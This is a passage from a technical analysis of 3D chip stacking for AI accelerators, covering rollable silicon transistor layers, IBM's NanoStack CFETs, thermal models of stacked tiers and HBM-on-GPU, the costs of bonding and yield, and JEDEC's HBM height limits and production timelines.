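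*A new way to build chips* (O'Boyle, 2026) describes how researchers peel a film of crystalline silicon, at most 10 nanometres thick, from a donor wafer and roll it onto a wafer that already has circuits. The film bonds at 200 °C or below. Doping, the step that adds impurities to control how silicon conducts, normally requires more than 600 °C, so the researchers dope the whole film before the transfer and use a transistor design that needs no further doping.

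The group built three layers of 625 transistors each, and 98 to 100% of them worked. The transistors carried about as much current as standard silicon transistors and at least three to four times as much as earlier monolithic devices made from other materials. The group also spread the six transistors of an SRAM cell over the three layers. *Silicon goes vertical with rollable transistor layers* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that the method can shrink a circuit's footprint to as little as a third.

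That yield is impressive for a university laboratory but far too low for a product. If 98% of transistors work, only 89% of six-transistor memory cells do, and a large accelerator has billions of such cells. Adding layers this way would also increase the heat, as bonding tiers does, because the transistors in each layer still use their usual energy to switch. Its advantage over bonding is that the vertical connections are 10 to 100 times as dense.

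Other groups avoid high temperatures by using semiconductors only a few atoms thick. *Three-dimensional integration of two-dimensional field-effect transistors* (2024) reports two tiers of molybdenum disulphide transistors, with more than 10,000 in each tier. *Enabling static random-access memory cell scaling with monolithic 3D integration* finds that stacking such transistors makes an SRAM cell about 40% smaller. These materials are even further from leading-edge production than the Illinois films.

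### Stacking inside the transistor pair

Logic circuits use two kinds of transistors, n-type and p-type, which switch on under opposite conditions. Designers normally place them side by side with a gap between them. In a complementary field-effect transistor (CFET), one sits above the other, so each pair takes up less of the wafer. Chipmakers have long expected CFETs to follow today's transistors.

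More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) describes the two main ways to make a CFET. A monolithic CFET grows all the layers on one wafer and then shapes both transistors. A sequential CFET bonds a second layer of silicon on top of the first transistor, so the n-type and p-type transistors can each use the crystal orientation in which they conduct best. But the bond adds capacitance and needs extremely accurate alignment.

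IBM announced a sequential design called NanoStack in June 2026. Its upper transistors sit slightly to one side of the lower ones so that wires can reach both directly. This offset lets stacking shrink a standard cell (a small ready-made circuit) by 51% compared with IBM's 2 nm process. The reduction is only 35% without the offset, because wires then have to go around one transistor to reach the other.

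Some of this density gain comes from ordinary shrinking. A NanoStack cell is four wiring tracks high, while the comparison chart shows six tracks for the older transistors. If the 2 nm cell also has six, removing two makes the cell 1.5 times as dense, and placing the wires and gates closer together supplies the remaining factor of nearly 1.4.

IBM and More Than Moore also count density differently. IBM divides about 100 billion transistors by the area of a fingernail, which it takes to be 150 square millimetres. More Than Moore uses an industry formula based on the sizes of two common cells:

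| Process | IBM's figure (million per mm²) | Industry formula (million per mm²) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM 2 nm, announced in 2021 | 333 | 219–273 |
| IBM NanoStack | 667 | 382–548 |
| TSMC N2, in production | – | 236 |

By the industry formula, NanoStack is 1.6 to 2.3 times as dense as the N2 chips now in production. More Than Moore accepts this as a true density gain because the transistors connect directly inside each cell. It rejects adding up the transistors in separate bonded layers, as Huawei does for its LogicFolding designs. It estimates a practical SRAM density for NanoStack of 55 to 59 megabits per square millimetre, compared with 38 on N2. That increase is far larger than SRAM's gains in the last two generations.

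The hardware is at an early stage. IBM (2026) has shown a working inverter, the simplest logic circuit, and expects production in five years at the earliest. IBM's *What is a nanostack* lists bonding layers that conduct heat better, inspection methods and design software among the work still to do. More Than Moore also expects CFETs to reach the market around 2031, first in smartphone processors or small AI chips. Large accelerators would follow. Doubling N2's density by 2031 would mean growth of about 12% a year, compared with 20% a year for NVIDIA's accelerators between the A100 and Rubin.

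IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip* estimates that an accelerator on this process could do about 9,000 trillion operations per second, six times as many as today's popular accelerators. That implies a baseline of 1,500 trillion, which is out of date. An H100 from 2022 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and Rubin does 17,500 trillion, or nearly 9,000 trillion on each of its two dies.

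IBM's energy projections matter more, because a CFET changes the transistors themselves and so can lower their switching energy, which a bonded tier cannot do. But IBM has published two incompatible figures for the saving. In its press release, it gives "70 percent greater energy efficiency" than its 2 nm chips, which works out to 41% less energy per operation. In its explainer, it gives 70% less energy consumption. With twice as many transistors per square millimetre at the same speed, the first figure would raise power density by about 20%, and the second would lower it by 40%.

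## How far does heat limit stacked processors?

Nearly all the power a processor draws turns into heat, and most of it leaves through one face of the package, where a cold plate (a metal block with liquid running through it) carries it away. A second full-power tier doubles the heat without enlarging that face, which is sceptics' main physical objection to stacking processors.

### Two tiers under one cold plate

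A one-dimensional model, in which heat flows straight from the transistors to the coolant, is enough to show the problem:

temperature rise = power density × thermal resistance

Thermal resistance here is the number of degrees a chip warms for each watt per square centimetre. In a stack, heat from the lower tiers also has to cross the joints between tiers. If there are n tiers and each produces q watts per square centimetre, the tier farthest from the cold plate is the hottest:

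temperature = coolant temperature + n × q × R + (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2) × q × r

R is the resistance between the top tier and the coolant, and r is the resistance of one joint. The last term grows quickly because the top joint carries the heat of every tier below it.

Long and colleagues simulated a logic die with HBM beside it, cooled by 45 °C water and a very effective cold plate. The die peaks at 62 °C when it produces 90 W/cm² of heat and at 71 °C when it produces 120 W/cm², so R is about 0.2. *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* (Chen, Lofrano and colleagues, 2026) models a microbump joint 13 micrometres thick with a thermal conductivity of 3.6 watts per metre per degree. Dividing the thickness by the conductivity gives an r of 0.036.

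At 120 W/cm² per tier, the model gives:

one tier: 45 + 120 × 0.2 = 69 °C

two tiers: 45 + 240 × 0.2 + 120 × 0.036 = 97 °C

The next table extends this to more tiers. Its last column uses the power density that NVIDIA's Rubin already sustains with liquid cooling, which Mo and colleagues put at 134 W/cm² or more. That would be about 2,300 watts across two full-size dies.

| Tiers | 90 W/cm² per tier | 120 W/cm² per tier | 134 W/cm² per tier |
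|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63 °C | 69 °C | 72 °C |
| 2 | 84 °C | 97 °C | 103 °C |
| 3 | 109 °C | 130 °C | 140 °C |
| 4 | 136 °C | 167 °C | 181 °C |

Long and colleagues allow logic to reach 105 °C. A two-tier stack stays just under that limit even at Rubin's power density, but a three-tier stack exceeds it in every column of the table.

Better joints would hardly change this, because almost all the extra temperature comes from pushing twice the heat through the same cold plate. In the two-tier example at 120 W/cm², the joint accounts for 4 of the 52 degrees. Hybrid bonds add even less, though they conduct heat less well than their copper content suggests. *Thermal and Acoustic Measurements of Hybrid Bonding Stacks* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports conductivities of 1.1 to 4.3 W/m·K in layers where simple averaging predicts 20 to 100. But the bond is only about a micrometre thick, so at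 those conductivities it adds roughly half a degree at 100 W/cm².

The temperature therefore depends heavily on how well that plate transfers heat. Long and colleagues also tried a plate that transfers 40% as much heat per degree, which raises R to about 0.35. Two tiers at 120 W/cm² would then reach 133 °C.

The model also assumes that each tier produces heat evenly, but real processors have hot spots. A thick die spreads heat sideways before it reaches the cold plate, but manufacturers grind stacked dies thin. *Opportunities and Challenges for 3D Systems and Their Design* (2025), which first appeared in 2009, found that a hot spot was about 50 °C hotter in thinned silicon at the same local power density. It still called the heat of a two-layer stack manageable. The mechanism is a more reliable guide than the 50 °C figure because processors were very different in 2009.

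Hot spots in different tiers can also line up. *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (Barua, Udoy and Aziz, 2026) describes an analysis of a commercial microprocessor split over two dies bonded face to face. Simply folding the design in two made the heat problem worse, but choosing which circuits went on which tier removed much of this effect. Designers can therefore reduce the problem through layout. This is harder for an accelerator, which consists largely of identical arithmetic blocks that are all busy at once, leaving fewer cool areas to place over the hot ones.

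### Why memory is the hard case

A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The charge leaks, and it leaks faster when the chip is hot, so the memory has to refresh each row by reading and rewriting it before the bits fade. According to Long and colleagues, HBM below 85 °C refreshes every 3.9 microseconds, and each refresh blocks a channel for 350 nanoseconds, or 9% of the time. Above 85 °C it has to refresh twice as often, so the blocked time rises to 18% and usable bandwidth falls by about a tenth.

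Mo and colleagues treat 85 °C as the safe target for a stack with DRAM and 95 °C as the hard limit. Logic can run hotter than that, so a processor that works well by itself may be too hot to stack with memory.

The order of the dies determines which part heat affects most. If the memory sits between the logic and the cold plate, the logic's heat has to cross every DRAM die. Twelve microbump joints with an r of 0.036 add 0.43 to the resistance, twice that of the entire path in the single-tier example, and make logic at 120 W/cm² about 52 °C hotter. Mo and colleagues' model for hybrid-bonded DRAM adds only 0.01 per layer, or 14 °C for twelve layers. Some of the disagreement about whether memory can sit on a processor comes from different assumptions about the resistance per layer.

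With the logic on top, its heat goes straight to the cold plate. The DRAM underneath can lose almost no heat except through the logic, so it ends up about as hot as the logic or slightly hotter. That is acceptable if the logic stays well below 85 °C, as it does in the single-tier example. d-Matrix's Raptor stacks its dies in this order. The drawback is that the logic's power and outside signals have to pass through the memory.

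### HBM on top of a GPU

The most prominent study of the problem comes from imec, which presented simulations of HBM stacked on a GPU at a conference in December 2025. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM-on-GPU architectures* (2025) describes a design with four HBM stacks, each with twelve hybrid-bonded DRAM dies, on top of one GPU, with the cooling above the memory. The simulations used realistic maps of where a GPU produces heat during AI training, so the results include hot spots.

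| Configuration | Peak GPU temperature | Performance cost |
|---|---|---|
| HBM beside the GPU | 69.1 °C | – |
| HBM on the GPU, no countermeasures | 141.7 °C | – |
| Before the clock reduction | 120 °C | None reported |
| GPU clock halved | Below 100 °C | Training steps 28% slower |
| All countermeasures combined | 70.8 °C | Presumably includes the 28% |

The drop from 141.7 to 120 °C apparently came from changes to the package, including removing the base die from the HBM, merging memory stacks, and improving the blocks of plain silicon that conduct heat past the memory. Cooling the package from both sides probably caused much of the final drop to 70.8 °C, though imec's announcement gives no separate figure for its effect.

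imec found a combination of known techniques that brings the stacked GPU to within two degrees of the ordinary one, but it requires cooling a second face and halving the clock, neither of which the ordinary GPU needs. James Myers of imec argues that the stacked package still performs better for its size, because up to four GPUs fit in one package. But a data centre usually runs short of money or electricity before space inside the package. A company whose GPUs each train 28% more slowly also needs about 39% more of them to do the same work.

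imec's follow-up, *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, starts from an improved version of this design that peaks at 121.7 °C. The researchers turned the DRAM dies on edge and put strips of heat-conducting material between them, so the GPU's heat can rise past the memory instead of through it. With silicon strips and the same memory capacity, the peak fell to 103.4 °C. A taller version with more memory reached 100.2 °C with copper strips and 86.9 °C with diamond. Packing in twice as many DRAM dies, with twice the bandwidth, brought the copper version back up to 118.7 °C.

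The extra bandwidth and capacity hardly shortened training time in simulation, because arithmetic had become the bottleneck. *Beyond HBM-on-GPU* therefore recommends the smallest design. With silicon strips, even that design runs hotter than Mo and colleagues' hard limit for DRAM.

Long and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about ordinary HBM stacks. They found no workable design with 256 gibibytes of HBM on top of the logic, even at 90 W/cm². With 128 gibibytes required and the logic at 120 W/cm², heat limited memory bandwidth to 3.1 terabytes per second, about a fifth of what HBM beside the processor delivered. A cold plate shaped to touch each part of the package raised that to 7.3. Putting the logic on top avoided the heat limit, but the DRAM could supply only 13.2 terabytes per second, less than the 14.9 from HBM at the side. For now, stacking standard HBM with a high-power GPU seems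 worse than placing it alongside. Stacking is more promising with custom DRAM that has fewer layers and with logic that gives off less heat.

### Running the logic slower

The easiest way to reduce the heat is to slow the processor down. Switching power is proportional to capacitance, the square of the voltage, and the clock speed, and a slower circuit can run at a lower voltage. If the voltage falls in proportion to the clock speed, as Mo and colleagues assume, power falls with the cube of the speed. Two tiers at 79% of full speed would then produce about as much heat as one tier at full speed, while doing about 1.6 times as much work.

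Real voltages can't fall that far. With the 0.35-volt threshold used earlier for a second tier of logic, the gain was only 1.4 times.

imec's result suggests that the saving can be smaller still. If its coolant was at 45 °C, halving the clock reduced the GPU's temperature rise from 75 degrees to about 55. Even at an unchanged voltage, half the clock speed means half the switching power. Much of the heat must therefore have come from sources that the slower clock did not affect, such as leakage, the memory, or parts of the GPU outside the cores.

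Ma and Patterson recommend a low clock and voltage specifically for decoding, which does so little arithmetic per byte that the arithmetic units mostly wait for data. Slowing them costs nothing until they become the bottleneck. For prefill and most training, which keep those units busy, a slower clock reduces output almost directly. (imec's training runs lost only 28% at half speed, presumably because they spent some of their time waiting for memory or other GPUs.)

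Decoding can run hot with large batches, which keep both the memory and the arithmetic units busy. Large-batch decoding was the hottest workload in Mo and colleagues' simulations, and many designs exceeded the 85 °C limit. The researchers still found fast designs within the limit for every workload, partly by using larger on-chip buffers so that the processor reads DRAM less often. All of those designs stayed below about 80 W/cm², or 60% of Rubin's power density. The researchers assumed weaker cooling than Rubin's, so the true limit on power density may be higher.

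### Cooler tiers, diamond and liquid

Another remedy is to put the hottest tier next to the cold plate and low-power circuits underneath, as AMD does with the cache in its MI300. In the model, adding a 20 W/cm² tier below a 120 W/cm² tier raises the peak temperature from 69 to about 74 °C, whereas adding a second 120 W/cm² tier raises it to 97 °C. Even in a worse position, a low-power tier may raise the peak only slightly. When imec's researchers inserted a tier of memory controllers between the GPU and the upright DRAM, the peak rose by about 4 °C.

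Designers who want many hot tiers have to get heat out of the middle of the stack. This is especially hard in monolithic 3D, where the tiers are very thin and sit between insulating layers that barely conduct heat. Mitra calculates that with four accelerator tiers and an advanced heat sink, 88% of the temperature rise occurs inside the stack. Metal columns can carry the heat upwards, but they take up space that circuits could use. The overhead is 5% of the area for three tiers and 78% for twelve.

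Mitra's group proposes **thermal scaffolding**, which combines such columns with layers of diamond that spread heat sideways towards them. The diamond has a thermal conductivity of 105, compared with 0.2 for the usual insulation, and manufacturers can grow it without damaging the wiring. In a hardware test structure, scaffolding cut the temperature rise to about a tenth of that with silicon dioxide. The group's simulated multi-tier designs need only 5.5% more area. However, diamond has twice the dielectric constant of the best current insulation, so wires surrounded by it have more capacitance and use more energy.

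Scaffolding reduces the resistance between tiers but does not improve the cold plate. In the model, three tiers at 120 W/cm² would still reach 117 °C if the joints had no resistance. Mitra also cites a copper surface that removes heat by boiling a liquid and transfers ten times as much heat per degree as Long and colleagues' plate. With that surface, R falls to about 0.11 and the three tiers reach 98 °C, or 85 °C if the joints have no resistance. A stack of several hot tiers needs both lower resistance between tiers and a better cooling surface.

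Liquid cooling inside the package can remove more heat because each tier has its own cooled surface, so heat no longer has to pass through all the tiers above. Mo and colleagues cite microchannels through the chip that can remove 14.1 kilowatts per square centimetre, about 100 times Rubin's power density. At that level, piping the liquid through the stack is a bigger obstacle than the physical limits on heat removal.

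In Long and colleagues' simulated upright DRAM, water flows through 50-micrometre gaps between the dies and carries away 85% of the package's 2.4 kilowatts. Pumping the required 3.2 litres per minute takes a pressure of 160 kilopascals along the length of each die, as the design is drawn, or 10 kilopascals up the short side. An electrically insulating liquid would be safer in a leak, but it removes less heat, so at 120 W/cm² it would cut the memory bandwidth from 45.2 to 26.9 terabytes per second. The simulation leaves out sealing the package and keeping the gaps from clogging, which are the problems a manufacturer would have to solve first.

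### Getting the power in

A stack also has to take in all the power it gives off as heat. At 0.75 volts, a processor that draws 1,800 watts needs 2,400 amperes. A second tier with the same power needs another 2,400 amperes through the same footprint. Doubling the current through the same wiring doubles the voltage drop and quadruples the heat produced in the wiring.

Voltage loss can become the limit before heat does. In Long and colleagues' upright design, the memory's connections could carry 64.3 terabytes per second, but the DRAM would then draw so much current that its supply voltage would drop by more than the permitted 5%. This limits the design to 45.2 terabytes per second. If the copper on the DRAM dies had twice the assumed resistance, bandwidth would fall to 24.3 terabytes per second.

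Delivering power from the back of the die reduces these losses, but one tier's current still has to pass through the other. Backside delivery can also make hot spots worse, because manufacturers grind away most of the silicon to reach the transistors from behind, and that silicon would otherwise spread the heat. Mitra suggests using the metal columns of the thermal scaffolding to carry power as well, so that cooling and power delivery don't take up separate space.

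### How many hot tiers fit

The model gives a rough answer if designers keep the average temperature at 85 °C, which leaves 20 degrees below the logic limit for hot spots. The next table gives the power each tier may then produce. The last column estimates the work done compared with a single tier at Rubin's power density. Its lower figures use the 0.35-volt threshold, its higher figures use the cube rule, and both ignore leakage.

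| Tiers | Power per tier (W/cm²) | Total power (W/cm²) | Work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | 134 | 1× |
| 2 | 92 | 183 | 1.7–1.8× |
| 3 | 57 | 170 | 1.9–2.2× |

Present cooling therefore allows one tier at Rubin's power, or two at about two-thirds of that power each, plus a few low-power tiers for cache or memory. If one of those tiers is DRAM, the 85 °C average leaves no margin for hot spots near it, so the logic has to run cooler still. A third high-power tier adds relatively little because every tier has to run slower to stay within the cooling limit.

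Two tiers are worthwhile only with excellent cooling. With the weaker cold plate that Long and colleagues tried, each tier could produce only 54 W/cm² of heat, so the stack's total power limit was slightly lower than that of a single tier under the same plate. The stack could still gain from running more transistors slowly, but two dies side by side could do the same.

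## Does stacking make computation cheaper, and how soon is it arriving?

Shrinking transistors used to make them cheaper. Manufacturers paid somewhat more to process each wafer but got about twice as many transistors from it, so a fixed budget bought more computing power with every generation. Adding a second tier doesn't bring the same saving, because its transistors come from another wafer that costs as much to process as the first, and the manufacturer also has to pay for bonding. On this view, stacking can make a processor faster but can't make computation cheaper.

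The objection is much weaker if shrinking transistors no longer makes them cheaper either. Some people in the industry think it stopped doing so more than a decade ago.

### Cost per transistor since 28 nm

At an industry conference in 2023, Milind Shah, Google's head of chip packaging, showed a chart of the cost of 100 million logic gates on successive manufacturing processes. Each generation used to cut that cost by about 30%. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Shah's chart shows the cost flat or rising since the 28 nm process, which TSMC put into mass production in 2012.

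TechSpot's *Google manager claims Moore's Law has been dead for 10 years* points out that Shah was supporting a claim Zvi Or-Bach made in 2014. Or-Bach runs MonolithIC 3D, a 3D integration company that stands to gain if chipmakers lose faith in shrinking transistors, so the claim is worth checking against other figures. Those for Apple's phone processors contradict it.

The analyst Ben Bajarin compared these processors from the 28 nm A7 to the 3 nm A18 Pro. TechSpot reports that the cost per square millimetre rose from $0.07 to $0.25, while the transistor count rose from one billion to 20 billion. Both chips measure roughly 100 square millimetres, so the cost per transistor fell by about 82%.

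But Bajarin also notes that the largest shrinks came early, and the latest steps look much more like Shah's chart. SemiAnalysis estimated that the densest version of TSMC's 3 nm process lowers the cost per transistor by about 15%, the weakest improvement for a major process in over 50 years. That version fits 56% more transistors into the same area, though most designs gain only about 30%.

Design & Reuse puts the price of a 2 nm wafer at $30,000 or more, up from about $20,000 at 3 nm. In *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, Sims cites the same price as a 66% increase. Both figures come from press reports, and large customers may pay less.

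| Step | Cost per area | Transistors per area | Cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm to 3 nm, Apple's processors | 3.6× | about 20× | 82% lower |
| 5 nm to 3 nm, densest version | 1.33× | 1.56× | 15% lower |
| 5 nm to 3 nm, typical design | 1.33× | 1.3× | 2% higher |
| 3 nm to 2 nm | 1.5–1.66× | 1.15–1.2× | 25–44% higher |

Transistors therefore kept getting cheaper well past 28 nm, but the price decline seems to have stopped around 3 nm. At the reported prices, adding a second tier of 3 nm transistors would cost less per transistor than moving to 2 nm if bonding and spoiled stacks add less than about 25% to the cost of the silicon. The 2 nm transistors would still use 25 to 30% less power than the 3 nm ones.

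### What a second tier costs

Manufacturers also pay for dies that don't work. Defects land on a wafer more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to contain one than a small die. The simplest model is:

yield = exp(−defect density × area)

At 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an 800 mm² die has an expected yield of exp(−0.8), or 45%, and a 400 mm² die has one of exp(−0.4), or 67%. A standard 300-millimetre wafer holds about 64 of the larger dies or 143 of the smaller ones. The table applies these figures to a $20,000 wafer. The untested rows leave out bonding failures.

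| Design | Share of dies that end up in a working product | Silicon cost per working product |
|---|---|---|
| One 800 mm² die | 45% | $695 |
| Two 400 mm² dies, bonded untested | 45% | $623 |
| Two 400 mm² dies, tested first, no bonding losses | 67% | $417 |
| Two 400 mm² dies, tested first, 5% of stacks lost | 64% | $439 |
| Two 800 mm² dies, bonded untested | 20% | $3,100 |
| Two 800 mm² dies, tested first, 5% of stacks lost | 43% | $1,460 |

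Splitting a large die in two does not improve yield if the manufacturer bonds the halves untested, because both have to work (0.67 × 0.67 = 0.45). The cost in the second row differs slightly because smaller dies waste less of a round wafer's edge. Testing the halves before bonding saves about 40% of the silicon cost, so bonding would have to ruin two stacks in five to cancel the saving. But a designer could save the same amount by placing the two halves side by side.

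The last two rows describe a full-size second tier, which a designer would need to double the transistor count. Without testing, only a fifth of these stacks would work. This is a problem for the finest connections, which manufacturers can make only by bonding whole wafers, including the bad dies.

Real yields are higher than these figures because an accelerator consists largely of identical blocks, so its maker can switch off a few faulty ones and still sell the die.

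The bonding machines seem to add little to the cost of a large logic die. Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) gives a reported price of about $15 million for one production system. If the system runs 7,000 hours a year for five years and bonds only 100 dies an hour, its purchase price comes to about $4 per die. That is roughly what the manufacturer loses per stack if one in a hundred of the $417 stacks fails. Polishing, thinning, cleaning and testing cost extra. The economics are less favourable for memory, because DRAM dies are cheaper and a stack needs a dozen or more bonds. At the same slow pace, 16 bonds would add nearly $70 to each stack.

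The cost of a second logic tier may be small relative to an accelerator's price. At these prices and yields, two full-size 3 nm dies cost about $1,400, and accelerators sell for tens of thousands of dollars. Doubling the silicon would add another $1,400 plus the cost of bonding. Under present cooling, two tiers could do about 1.7 to 1.8 times the work of one, so each operation would use 11 to 18% more logic silicon. The whole accelerator could still become cheaper per operation if the memory can keep up and the seller doesn't raise the price in proportion.

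The economic objection is stronger for the industry as a whole. Stacking increases the number of transistors in a package but not the number made on each wafer, so if leading-edge wafers are scarce, every second tier uses dies that could have run at full speed in another accelerator.

### When an expensive stack pays off

Buyers ultimately want cheap results, such as tokens from a language model. A processor that costs twice as much produces cheaper tokens if it produces more than twice as many. Faster memory can make this possible because arithmetic speed has grown faster than memory speed. At Hot Chips in August, the American memory maker Micron said that accelerators' arithmetic speed grows about threefold every two years, while the bandwidth of HBM-type memory grows less than twofold, according to ServeTheHome's *Micron Evolving Memory Architectures for AI at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

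The simulated speed-ups from stacked memory limit how much a stacked processor can cost and still break even. Li and colleagues found an average gain of 2.53-fold in decoding, so a stacked processor could cost up to 2.5 times as much as an H200, before counting the electricity it saves. Mo and colleagues found a 1.30-fold gain for one model in large batches, which would lower the limit to 1.3 times. In Long and colleagues' results, a package with upright DRAM serves about as many users as two ordinary packages with HBM, so it has to cost less than two of them.

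AI companies already buy HBM for its bandwidth, even though a bit of HBM takes far more silicon than a bit of ordinary memory. Micron's Sumit Sadana puts the ratio at 3 to 1 for HBM3E, meaning that making 100 bits of it requires giving up about 300 bits of DDR memory. TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports that Sadana expects the ratio to reach nearly 4 to 1 by HBM4E. Micron attributes the current ratio to the design of the memory, its packaging and the difficulty of making it.

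An accelerator with eight 36-gigabyte stacks therefore uses wafers that could have held 864 gigabytes of DDR memory at the first ratio, or about 1,150 at the second. Micron also calculates that eight 12-layer HBM4 stacks can contain more than eight times as much silicon as the GPU die they serve. ServeTheHome blames the current memory shortage on manufacturers shifting production to HBM and on the amount of memory AI data centres use.

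Bonding DRAM directly to a processor would not necessarily reduce this demand. Fast DRAM holds less data per square millimetre, so a given capacity could take even more wafers. Customers may also have less bargaining power. Sadana expects the work of designing and qualifying custom HBM to limit many projects to one or two suppliers, compared with the three that now make HBM4 for NVIDIA's Rubin systems.

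Older processes can make some tiers cheaper, though the saving is smaller than wafer prices suggest. In Bajarin's figures, a square millimetre at 28 nm costs 72% less than at 3 nm. This saves money on circuits that hardly shrink, such as those that carry signals on and off the chip. SRAM did shrink until recently, so it takes up more area on older processes. In WikiChip Fuse's example, SRAM that occupies 12.6 square millimetres on N3 needs about 45 on N16. At $0.25 per square millimetre, the N3 version costs $3.15. The N16 version would cost the same even at the 28 nm price, which is lower than N16's.

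N5 suits a cache better than N3 because its SRAM cells are no larger and, as SemiAnalysis' figures imply, its wafers cost about a quarter less. The saving on the cache is modest once the manufacturer has paid for bonding, so the stronger reason to move the cache is still the space it frees for arithmetic.

### Who is buying hybrid bonders

Manufacturers are ordering hybrid bonders, the machines used for stacking, which suggests that stacking makes economic sense. Besi, the Dutch company that leads the market for these machines, reported in February that 18 customers had ordered more than 150 systems (Besi, 2026). One leading logic manufacturer had installed six production lines containing 30 of them. By the end of September, the totals had risen to 23 customers and more than 215 systems, according to *What Does Besi Do?* (Sean, 2026). These totals count all orders since the product began,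 so they include some machines that are not yet in use.

The orders come from makers of logic, memory and optical links, but only the logic makers use hybrid bonding in high volume. One memory customer ordered bonders from Besi to develop current and future generations of HBM. Yu (2026) reports in *SK hynix hybrid bonding push signals next phase of HBM packaging race* that SK hynix is preparing the technology early. A bonder from a Korean rival of Besi is under evaluation on one of SK hynix's production lines.

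In May 2025 Samsung publicly committed to hybrid bonding for HBM4, and SK hynix held it in reserve, but both then stayed with microbumps. *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM* (Wang, 2026) cites industry sources who think the near-term case for hybrid bonding has weakened but the long-term case remains intact.

Technical problems explain part of the delay. In *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*, Chiang (2026) points to the heat of the process, its cost, and dishing, which happens when polishing leaves the copper pads too far below the insulator to meet. The risk of a failed bond also grows with the height of the stack. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 89% of stacks with 12 bonds work, but only 82% of those with 20. Samsung is working with equipment makers on ultrasound and X-ray inspection to find tiny gaps in the bonds.

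Memory makers have also found cheaper ways to get the benefits they wanted from hybrid bonding. Hybrid bonding makes a stack thinner and helps heat escape, and Samsung claims it improves thermal resistance by over 20%. But Samsung and SK hynix are also testing separate heat-conducting structures for HBM5. Customers have shown little interest in 16-layer stacks so far, and TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026) quotes an industry executive who expects 12 layers to remain the mainstream choice for HBM4E. Some manufacturers are making the DRAM dies wider, which adds capacity without adding layers.

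### The height limit

The cheapest way to avoid hybrid bonding is to allow taller stacks. JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, sets the maximum height. News reports from 2026 give conflicting accounts of what it has done, largely because they mix up two changes.

JEDEC has already made the first change, raising the height limit from 720 to 775 micrometres, which let HBM4 keep its microbumps. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware dated this decision to earlier that year, but JEDEC published the HBM4 standard in April 2025.

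The second change would raise the limit again, but there is no sign that JEDEC has adopted it. In March 2026, TrendForce's *Industry Weigh 825–900 μm HBM Thickness for 20-High Stacks* (2026) reported discussions of 825 to 900 micrometres. In April, TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) gave a figure of around 900, and in July TrendForce reported a range of 900 to 1,000. Although the April headline uses the word "plans", the article reports only that JEDEC is considering the change.

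Dividing each limit by the number of dies shows why the change matters. The table includes one base die as well as the DRAM dies, and excludes any covering material.

| DRAM layers | Height limit (µm) | Room per die, including its joint (µm) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 720 | 55 |
| 12 | 775 | 60 |
| 16 | 775 | 46 |
| 20 | 775 | 37 |
| 20 | 900 | 43 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 48 |

Under the present height limit, each layer of a 20-layer stack would have 37 micrometres. A microbump joint 13 micrometres thick, as in imec's model, would leave only 24 micrometres for the die. A hybrid bond takes up almost no height, so the die could use nearly all 37. If the limit were raised to 1,000 micrometres, a 20-layer stack would have slightly more room per die than a 16-layer stack has now, and this reason for hybrid bonding would mostly disappear.

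The present height limit for memory stacks matches the thickness of the processor's wafer because, as Jaesik Lee of SK hynix explained at Hot Chips, manufacturers grind the processor and the memory stacks to the same height before they attach the cold plate. TrendForce notes that TSMC's hybrid bonding method for stacking logic adds several tens of micrometres to the processor's height, and that NVIDIA and Amazon reportedly plan to use it. Taller processors would leave room for taller memory stacks, so the use of hybrid bonding in logic may delay its adoption in memory.

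Reports also differ on which generation would first get a higher limit. The April report says HBM4E, while the July report links the change to 20-layer stacks, including HBM5. According to DIGITIMES, JEDEC usually settles such standards 12 to 18 months before commercial production. Micron plans to ramp up HBM4E in 2027, which leaves little time to change the limit for the first products. HBM5 seems more likely, though a later HBM4E with 20 layers could also use the extra height.

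The forecasts for hybrid bonding are easier to reconcile, because they come from different companies. Samsung may use it for some 16-layer HBM4E. SK hynix does not expect it to be ready before HBM5, although its packaging chief, Lee Kang-wook, considers it essential for 20 layers or more. Chiang warns that it could be delayed until after HBM5. Besi, which sells the bonding machines and so has an interest in their adoption, expects memory makers to start using them within two years.

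### Production dates

The HBM delay is weak evidence against 3D integration in general. HBM is already a stack, and memory makers are postponing a more expensive way to join the dies because the cheaper one still works. The delay does suggest that manufacturers will pay for finer connections only when they run out of alternatives. Logic makers reached that point earlier because cache and compute dies need far more connections between them than microbumps allow.

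DRAM bonded to a processor may appear first in small devices. PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer backed by the DRAM maker Nanya, plans to ship such memory in 2027. According to Downing (2026), in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*, the company is targeting AI hardware outside data centres, and design fees support it until then.

| What the manufacturer bonds | Date | Basis |
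|---|---|---|
| SRAM cache to AMD processors | Several years ago | Shipping |
| Intel's compute dies to base dies | First half of 2026 | Shipping |
| PieceMakers' DRAM to small AI processors | 2027 | Company plan |
| DRAM layers in some Samsung HBM4E | 2027 at the earliest | Industry reports and Micron's HBM4E schedule |
| TSMC's A14 logic to A14 logic | 2029 | Company roadmap |
| DRAM layers in SK hynix's HBM5 | Around the end of the decade | Company statement and press estimate |
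| DRAM to data-centre accelerators in volume | By the end of the decade | Besi's expectation |

The later dates are the least certain. Samsung abandoned its plan for HBM4 within about a year of announcing it, and TSMC's bond pitch target for 2029 is now coarser than the one it had once set for 2027. A roadmap date usually marks when a manufacturer is ready to take orders. A customer then has to design an accelerator around the process, test it and build up production. Even if TSMC keeps to its schedule, large AI chips with two full tiers of A14 logic may not be common before the early 2030s.

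## Can stacked chips on older processes match the newest ones?

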